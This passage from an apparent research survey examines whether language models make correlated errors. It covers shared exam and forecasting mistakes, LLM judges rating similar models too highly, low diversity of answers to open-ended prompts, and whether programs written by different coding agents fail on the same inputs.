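Results on a second dataset are harder to explain by wrong labels. On 300 pairs of responses about safety, the same three frontier models agreed with the labels 71% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.60. If the models' own errors were independent, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce these results. But people disagree about which of two responses is safer, so the models may share a judgement that differs from the labellers' without being mistaken.

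A similar objection applies to forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But whether an event happens depends partly on chance. If an event with a true probability of 70% fails to occur, every forecaster who correctly said 70% is off by the same amount. Forecasters who always gave the true probability would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, so the 0.77 reflects chance as well as shared mistakes.

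Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from different companies 3,000 yes/no questions about writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. In 75 of these, the models answered that a script had a religious use when the database listed none. Fukui attributes the shared errors to shared training text. That may be right, but it is partly a judgement call by whoever compiled the database how much religious use a script needs to count.

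### Estimates and human disagreement

Fermi estimation questions have no answer options, so models can't match just by picking the same tempting option or favouring the same letter. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which pulled their answers towards about a million. This shared tendency explained a median of only 17% of the variation in a model's average error from question to question. After the researchers removed its effect, the average errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

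An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Leaving those questions out changed the models' combined average error per question by only 5.3%, so wrong reference answers are not the main source of the shared error. This may not hold for models that are right nine times out of ten, because the models in this study were often off by a factor of a hundred or more, and their own errors far outweighed those in the reference answers. The study also can't separate the effect of shared knowledge from that of misleading features of the questions.

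Combining answers hardly helped. A team of thirty copies of one model had a median error only 1.7% lower than that of a single copy, whereas unbiased and independent answers would have lowered it by 74% to 79%. When the models could see each other's answers and revise their own, they came to agree almost completely, but their estimates were about as wrong as before. Teams that mixed five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies, but they did not beat a team of copies of the best of the five.

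Another way to avoid a faulty answer key is to compare models with the full range of human answers. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used three sets of questions about what follows from a sentence or what explains an event, with many people labelling each question. They measured how far the share of models choosing each label was from the share of people choosing it. They then calculated how many randomly chosen human labels would, on average, be equally far from the shares for all the people.

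The 32 models were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels on the three sets. Adding similar models without limit would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. When Li and colleagues scored each model only on whether it matched a single official label, the panels were equivalent to about two independent votes.

The low numbers don't all come from mistakes. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, and every model picks the most popular one. The squared distance between the models' answers and the human distribution is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. A single random human label has an expected squared distance of 0.54, and averaging n labels divides that by n. The panel therefore matches human opinion about as closely as 0.54/0.26, or about two, human labels, however many models it has, even though every model is right by majority opinion. The study shows that a large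 panel of models adds little variety, but it doesn't measure how much of their agreement is error.

### When one model grades another

Developers often use one model, called a judge, to grade the answers of another. If both make the same mistake, the judge will mark it as correct. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others. Both are wrong on the remaining 20 questions. If their wrong answers match on 12 of these, the judge will mark 72 of the weaker model's answers as correct, when only 60 are.

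*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this pattern on both leaderboards when it used one model's answers as the key for judging the others. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. They underrated stronger models because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic setup, in which nine models judged free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the answer key. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the 7-billion-parameter version a score of 71% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a score of 67%, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against the smaller Qwen's 41%. The bias also extended to models from other families. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers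 resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

Shared mistakes also reduce what one model can learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes.

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard approximation for the number of independent judges they are worth is

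n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For the three frontier judges tested by Hossain and colleagues, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent votes. Counting every vote as independent can make a chance difference between two systems look real. With ten open-weight judges, Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of comparisons were statistically significant only when they treated the votes as independent. Correlated votes carry less information even when a faulty label causes the correlation, so this problem arises whether the judges or the labels are right.

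Adding weaker but different judges can increase independence, though not always accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges on RewardBench rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges from different companies scored higher on their own, at 93.3%. Li and colleagues had more success by replacing at most two members of small panels, swapping strong models that duplicated each other for models ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. The new panels were slightly more accurate and matched the distribution of human labels better.

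Similar judgements also matter outside testing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated 20 employers who each used a different model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings were random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so 20% is an upper limit on the share who would lose out because the models make the same mistakes.

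## Similarity of answers to open-ended prompts

A request for a metaphor about time has many good answers, so two models that both compare time to a river weren't forced to agree by the task. Agreement on open-ended prompts is therefore stronger evidence of shared habits than matching answers on an exam are. It isn't proof, because people have favourite answers too, and the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Studies of open-ended prompts therefore also need a baseline for how similar the answers of unrelated writers would be.

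### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them for its main tests. In the main analysis, 25 models each answered every prompt 50 times at settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers measured the similarity of two answers as the cosine between their embeddings.

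In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Random pairs of answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some overlaps were word for word. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

The best-known example is a prompt that asks for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted all 1,250 answers in two dimensions, they saw two main groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They did not establish the cause, but suggested shared data pipelines and AI-written training data as possible explanations.

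### A stricter baseline

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that random pairs of answers are too easy a baseline. A blurb for a new religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen share no topic, so any two answers to the same prompt will look similar by comparison. A fairer baseline is a pair of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

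This baseline uses answers from 43 models in the original study's data. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% still passed the 0.8 threshold when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 32% did when a clustering algorithm sorted them. In the original study, 61% of pairs passed even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, about two to three times the baseline rate.

That 61% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, so the excess is mainly evidence that each model repeats itself. The evidence that different models give similar answers is weaker. Their average similarity is as low as 0.71 for some pairs of models, and pairs of answers with different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. But this baseline may be too strict, because models wrote those answers too, so the comparison would hide any style that all the models share.

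The time metaphors consist of one dominant answer and many rarer ones, so the earlier description of two clusters was wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 80.5% mentioned a river. Sculptors appeared in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. In the original study's data, 90.2% of answers mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The correction hardly weakens the case for convergence, because two answers drawn at random from the new collection would both mention a river about 65% of the time. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

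Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, partly because the alternative sampling method had failed to restore variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the prompt instead, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings raised the measured diversity of answers, and the poet prompt more than tripled one measure. Among answers the labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the labelling model failed to classify many more answers. The rewordings may therefore have changed the language more than the ideas. The study didn't test whether the answers were any good.

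### One-word answers

Much of this dispute is about what a cosine of 0.8 means. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided that question by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Each of 105 models, including recent versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, answered 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" eight times per prompt. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. When the prompt was "Pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 categories, the most common answer made up at least 80% of responses, and its median share across all categories was 58%.

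The one-word format doesn't seem to cause this, since oak was just as dominant when Parikh dropped the length limit. Word frequency doesn't explain it either. In all but 14 of the 96 categories, the models also gave a word that is more common than their top answer. A program that picked from the same words in proportion to their frequency would choose the top answers 12% of the time on average, whereas the models chose them 63% of the time.

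Parikh also scored each model by averaging −log₂ p over its answers, where p is roughly the share of other models' answers that match. A score of 1 bit corresponds to a typical share of one half, and each further bit halves that share. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conformist model, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least, at 5.30 bits, or a share of about 2.5%. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist, but Claude's fifth generation reversed that trend.

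"Name a tree" may be understood as a request for a typical tree, and people would then mostly say oak too. Parikh therefore compared the models' answers with existing data on what people name when given a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that both datasets covered.

### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. They embedded each set of answers and measured variety as one minus the cosine, so higher numbers mean more varied answers:

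| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an everyday object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| A chain of associations from one word | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's. The gap in variety remained when Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses (0.708 for models, 0.850 for people), so differences in phrasing don't explain it. Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible raised their variety on the first test to 0.576, closing about two fifths of the gap. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the census suggests that newer ones are no more varied.

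Five Llama models were hardly more alike than models from different companies, with a variety of 0.441 for the Llama models and 0.445 for the others. This suggests that common ancestry isn't the main cause of the similarity. But five models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and Parikh found that related models share specific rare answers more often than expected.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) includes the human answers that the original Hivemind study lacked, though for different prompts. It tested 23 open-weight models on 390 prompts in 13 languages, each also answered by about three volunteers. Two people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.857 for two answers from the same model. Using different models instead of one therefore closes about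 half the gap in variety between a single model and people.

The difference between 0.750 and 0.657 is smaller than would be expected from the Hivemind's headline numbers. Part of it may be due to length, because the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the results for single models, but Davey and colleagues didn't repeat this check for pairs of different models. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque, where some of the smaller models produced gibberish.

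*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories by ten models resembled one another more than stories by users of a Reddit writing forum did. Sampling more randomly or telling the models what to avoid did little to reduce the similarity. Role-play doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a metaphor-writing experiment in which no group of simulated writers matched the variety of human writers.

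Longer lists leave more room for variety. For *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) asked three chatbots for lists of 200 dates in world history. On average, two ChatGPT lists shared only 18 of every 100 events, and a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. But the chatbots consistently omitted some events. The fall of Angkor never appeared among 70,000 events, while the fall of Rome appeared hundreds of times.

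### Why one model's answers vary less than its training data

A model trained to imitate human writing should in principle produce writing that is about as varied. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) tested this by comparing human and model-written reviews of 742 books. On a positivity scale from 0 to 1, human reviews averaged above 0.95 for only 2.8% of the books, and reviews by Llama 2 before post-training did so for 5.9%. The figure was 44.7% for Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on example conversations; 82.1% for Meta's own chat version, which also learned from human ratings; and 100% for GPT-4.

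Less variety can come with better quality. Wu and colleagues also compared correct solutions to 100 easy programming problems and found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a narrower range of algorithms than people did. But the models' solutions ran faster and used less memory, and their attempts were more often correct than people's.

Training on human ratings can make a model's answers less varied even when the raters have no strong preferences. According to earlier research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to prefer answers that an untuned model is already likely to give, even among equally correct ones. Suppose a model asked for a metaphor for time chooses a river in 40% of its answers and each of six other images in 10%. If the raters' preference for typical answers squares each probability before they are rescaled to add up to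 1, the river's share rises to 73% (0.16 out of 0.22). If two companies' models both started with a mild preference for the river, both would end up choosing it most of the time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the training objective as a cause of low variety. Maximising the average reward gives a model no incentive to vary its answers, so it can settle on one of several equally good ones. This alone wouldn't explain why models from different companies settle on the same answer, which would also require a common starting preference or raters with similar tastes.

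### Which stage of training is responsible

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) names post-training as the cause that earlier research has identified most consistently. Newer experiments try to pin down the stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish every stage. The versions went through up to three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

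| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning alone reduced variety only slightly here, although none of its rewards were for creative writing. The example answers used to train Think came from just two other models, which may explain its large early loss of variety. If so, distillation can reduce a model's variety as well as make it resemble its teachers. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

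Parikh also found that fine-tuning on example answers was the largest step towards the other models' favourite words. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that this stage only reveals favourites from pretraining. They fine-tuned a base Llama model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors that taught it the format but covered none of the five test topics. The model still showed a clear favourite for four of the five. Adding one example that used the model's existing favourite for a topic raised that favourite's share to between 48% and 92%, while a single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect. However, the model did adopt an implausible metaphor after training on five to seven copies of it, so their claim that fine-tuning can't introduce new favourites is too strong.

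Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models without fine-tuning. With a plain prompt, the models compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama compared it to a river in 87% of responses, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

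This is good evidence that some shared favourites exist before post-training, and it fits a finding from Wenger's lab, reported by Kayser-Bril, that models are more similar when their training data overlaps more. But "Sure! Happy to help." is typical chatbot phrasing, and the web text used to train recent base models already contains a lot of chatbot output. The favourites could come from earlier AI models instead of human writers. Repeating the experiment with a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

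## Whether programs written by different models fail on the same inputs

Shared mistakes are easier to identify in programs than in metaphors for time, because no metaphor for time is the correct one. Researchers can run each program on a million inputs and record exactly which ones it fails on. If programs failed independently, N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among separately written programs, would be highly reliable.

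In 1978, engineers proposed writing several versions of the same program, but few could afford to. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two exceptions. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two programs on different processors, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Coding agents have now made extra versions cheap, but the versions may not fail independently.

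### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same Pascal program without discussing it with each other. The program, part of a hypothetical anti-missile system, had to read up to 100 radar points, check fifteen conditions (such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

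Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from program to program so that they wouldn't remove the same bugs from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 yes/no outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, only 127 coincident failures would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson measured the gap with a z-value, the difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the standard deviation. Their z-value was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to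 reject independence at the 99% level.

About half of the bugs the researchers found appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at their programs' limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and checked for only one. This bug caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, so the same mistake can produce quite different failure counts. All the shared bugs the researchers had analysed involved students from both universities.

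Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The main limitation, though, is that the test ignores differences in difficulty between inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had shown that these differences alone can cause coincident failures, so the 1,255 coincident failures don't prove that the students' common education caused them.

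Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes of three programs were still, on average, about ten times more reliable than single programs. More exactly, the published counts of how many programs failed on each input show that a single program failed on 702 of the million inputs on average, and a majority of three on 37. But individual systems varied a lot, and some votes of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

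### When different methods help

The students worked from one specification, in one language, with no instruction to do things differently. For developers who deliberately use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing, Littlewood and Miller replaced the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula with a covariance. If a(x) and b(x) are the fractions of programs written with methods A and B that fail on input x, then

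P(both fail) = E[a·b] = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard, and negative if they find different inputs hard.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard for each method and that a program fails on half of its hard inputs. Each program then fails on 5% of all inputs, whatever the other does. The joint failure rate depends on how many inputs are hard for both:

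| Inputs hard for both methods | Inputs on which both programs fail |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same inputs) | 2.5% |
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.25%, as under independence |
| None | 0% |

Even a partial difference between the methods therefore helps a great deal. It is harder to make programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 1986 experiment, and a negative one only in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that second experiment rather contrived.

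These results assume a system that works as long as either program works. A majority vote among three programs can fail more often than any one of them. Suppose three inputs each make up 1% of use. Method A always fails on inputs 1 and 2, method B on 1 and 3, and method C on 2 and 3. Each program alone fails 2% of the time, but the vote fails 3% of the time because two wrong programs outvote the correct one on each of the three inputs. Littlewood and colleagues warn that diversity can hurt in this way, and that a very different method does not help if its programs are much worse.

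For AI-written code, then, it matters whether models from different companies act as different methods or as several students from the same class.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in June 2026. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several versions of Qwen. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. The agents received the original specification, fifteen worked examples and a function for comparing numbers, but no hints about algorithms.

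Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 acceptance tests. Twelve didn't deliver the required program, five produced programs that crashed, and four gave a wrong output. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on one million inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own reference program.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
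| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| z-value | 100.5 | 29.2 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Mean failures of a single program | 702 | 387 |
| Mean failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |

Individually, the agents' programs were better than the students'. Shape of Code notes that later studies with people also found much lower error rates than in 1986, so the students are a weak standard. Voting cut the students' failures by a factor of 19 but the agents' by only a factor of 3, so a majority vote of three agents' programs failed more often than a majority vote of three students' programs. The z-values don't reflect this, because they count the inputs on which at least two programs fail but ignore how many fail on each. About 90% of the students' coincident failures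 involved two, three or four programs, while nearly all of the agents' involved eighteen.

### A mistake about circles

The count of 18 programs is a reconstruction, but it fits all the published totals. In it, those 18 programs fail together on the same 419 inputs and one other pair fails together on 10 more, for a total of 429 coincident failures.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs compute the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which is often smaller. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a line. The circle through them has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) also encloses them. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with the bug reports that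 they don't.

The acceptance tests were unlikely to catch this bug. It shows up on 419 of a million inputs, so it had only about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests.

The bug also explains why voting helped so little. A majority of three fails on those 419 inputs if at least two of its members have the bug. Of the 17,296 possible triples, 4,590 contain exactly two of the eighteen programs and 816 contain three, for a total of 5,406. Another 46 triples contain the other pair. That makes 5,452, which is exactly the number of triples that Ron and colleagues found to fail at least once. The average also matches:

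(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99 failures.

If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3.

The circle bug was in 37.5% of single programs, and in 31% of triples at least two of the three programs had it, so the majority vote was wrong. Voting among three programs greatly reduces the errors from a shared bug only when the bug is much rarer than this. If more than half of the versions have the bug, voting makes the errors more common.

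Even the drop from 387 to 131 depends heavily on one program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures and majorities of three about 123. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. That is fair for protection against a single bad program, but the strategy doesn't protect against the mistake that many of the models made.

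Changing the company or the language made little difference to which inputs a faulty program failed on. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of those built with the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those built with different systems. The figures were 63% for pairs in the same language and 55% for pairs in different languages. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, most of these configurations were not different methods. Codex was an exception. None of its eleven admitted programs failed on any input, so any one of them would have done at least as well as a vote.

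### What the replication can't settle

Some of the agents' agreement on mistakes must come from the problem itself, because people had trouble with the same program. According to Ron and colleagues, a later analysis of the students' programs also traced most of their coincident failures to a few kinds of bug, mostly in geometric calculations. Shared training data may have contributed to the bug found in eighteen programs. Formulas for the circle through three points are common in textbooks and code, and a model that has seen them often might use one without checking whether it fits.

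The 48 programs also come from far fewer than 48 independent developers. Each model wrote up to three, and many of the models are successive versions from the same company. A model that gets the circle condition wrong will probably do so in all three languages. This could explain part of the difference between the models and the students, who each wrote one program. Comparing only one program per model, or one per company, would be fairer but would leave very few programs.

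Each configuration also got only one attempt. Another run of the same model might have had the bug or avoided it, so the experiment can't separate a model's tendencies from luck. Students could debug their programs before submitting them, but a coding agent whose program failed the acceptance tests could not try again. Most importantly, the results come from one specification and mostly from one bug. Voting could easily have done much better or much worse on a different problem.

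Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their evidence supports this for only a few failures. The circle condition requires three points that "cannot all be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius, which is clear enough. Knight and Leveson had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, and they thought that none of the bugs their students' programs had in common came from ambiguity.

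One real ambiguity in the specification is that its glossary allows programmers to measure an angle in either direction. The direction makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compare numbers to only six significant digits, so in borderline cases the two directions give different answers. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason, and they are probably the pair that failed together on 10 inputs. They arguably followed the specification and only disagreed with the reference program.

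Ordinary requests for software are much vaguer than this specification, so misunderstandings probably matter more in practice. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) grouped candidate programs by how they behaved on generated tests. This removed nearly all random errors, and almost every remaining failure came from a misread or poorly specified request. Voting has the same weakness, because a group of models of any size still judges a program against a specification that the group did not write and cannot question (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026).

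### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) came out a month after the study by Ron and colleagues and used many small problems instead of one long specification. The researchers gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompts, making 900 programs across all the models. One prompt simply asked for a solution, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked for something unconventional.

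The team discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test. The study compares the failures of the remaining 19%, which passed the basic tests but failed at least one other.

For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures fell on random tests. If there are ten tests and each program fails two, they would share an average of 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4 failures by chance. The score is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation of the number shared by chance, which is 0.53 in this example. If both programs fail the same two tests, the score is (2 − 0.4) / 0.53 ≈ 3.

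The average score on ordinary inputs was 2.04. With ten tests the score cannot exceed 3, so the overlap was at least two thirds of the maximum. On edge cases, such as the largest inputs a problem allows, the average was 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues take this as a sign that failures overlap more on difficult inputs, but each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, which raises the maximum to roughly 4.4. As a share of the maximum, the average rose only from about 68% to 77%.

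They also measured how much voting helped. They calculated how often a vote would get every test right if the programs failed independently, and then reported what share of that possible improvement real votes achieved:

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
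| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models clearly helps, since voting among programs written by one model achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain. Different models act as somewhat different methods here, more so than in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, hardly matters. Schaeffer and colleagues had similarly found that new prompts changed the wording of metaphors more than the ideas.

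Average reliability rose only slightly in absolute terms, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These figures probably cover only ordinary inputs, because by the study's other numbers just 68% of the admitted programs passed every test. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS scored 0.98 alone. A vote of fifteen models on questions about Colombian law likewise did worse than the best single model.

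Majority voting may be a poor way of using several models. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) tested ten models and found that choosing the most popular program often selected a common mistake. A selection rule that favoured differences between the candidates achieved up to 95% of the group's theoretical maximum, so the correct program was often among the candidates but in the minority.

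### Hard tests, slow programs and selected problems

Nogueira and colleagues use a baseline that assumes all tests of a problem are equally hard for a given program. Because they know this isn't true, they analysed ordinary inputs and edge cases separately, but difficulty still varies within each group. Programmers with nothing in common would therefore also fall short of the full gain, so the figure of 0.43 doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the models. The study would need the same figure for human contestants to show that.

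The researchers' manual analysis of about 650 programs helps explain why failures overlap. On one problem, many programs used a loop whose running time grows with the input instead of a direct formula, and they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. On another, programs reserved too much memory and crashed. Such failures can overlap even if the models don't make the same mistake about the problem, since any slow program will have trouble with a large input. The models do share a tendency to write slow programs, though many human beginners may have it too.

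Counting shared failures can exaggerate shared reasoning errors, but it can also underestimate them, because programs with the same flaw can fail on different inputs. In one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how values were arranged in it. The two students' programs with the straight-line bug are a similar case.

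*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that models' patterns of errors in code cluster tightly, while people's are spread widely. If the difficulty of the inputs were the only cause of overlap, people's errors should cluster too. But human contestants differ more in skill and training than a group of recent models, which would spread out their errors even if the models had no special bias.

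The same paper warns that tests written by models tend to target the mistakes that models typically make. This could be a problem for Nogueira and colleagues, who used GPT-5 mini to generate their test inputs, because such tests would reveal shared failures more often than unusual ones. They checked how thorough the tests were and found that, on average, the tests exercised 96.7% of the lines in the reference solutions and detected 86% of small, deliberately inserted errors. This makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

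The results also depend on the choice of problems. The team started with 1,651 problems and removed 824 as too hard, 342 as too easy, 255 as too short and 6 because they allowed several valid outputs. This makes sense for a study of failures, because there is little to compare if nearly all programs pass or nearly all fail. But the results therefore describe problems that models often get partly wrong. On routine tasks, most programs would be correct, so voting would have little to improve.

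None of the twelve models was among the most capable available in 2026, partly because of cost. Ron and colleagues used stronger ones, but companies have since replaced many of those too. Both results may therefore describe current frontier models less well if shared failures change as models improve.

### Whether stronger models fail more alike

The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models make more similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The lowest overlap score between two models was 0.80, for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The highest was 2.40, for two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. On exam questions, however, Goel and colleagues and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* both found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* interprets the work of Goel and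 colleagues as suggesting that the most capable groups of models may be the least diverse.

Nogueira and colleagues suggest that strong models avoid simple errors that weak models have in common. Their fault analysis supports this. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time on one problem, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

But this shows only that strong models fail differently from weak ones. Only a few of the twelve models were strong, so a strong model's average overlap with the others mostly reflects comparisons with weaker models. Goel and colleagues, by contrast, compared models of similar accuracy. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, voting achieved only a moderate share of the possible gain for pairs of strong models, and the largest share for GPT-OSS paired with the considerably weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. Voting generally helped most where failures overlapped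 least, so two strong models probably fail more alike than that pair does.

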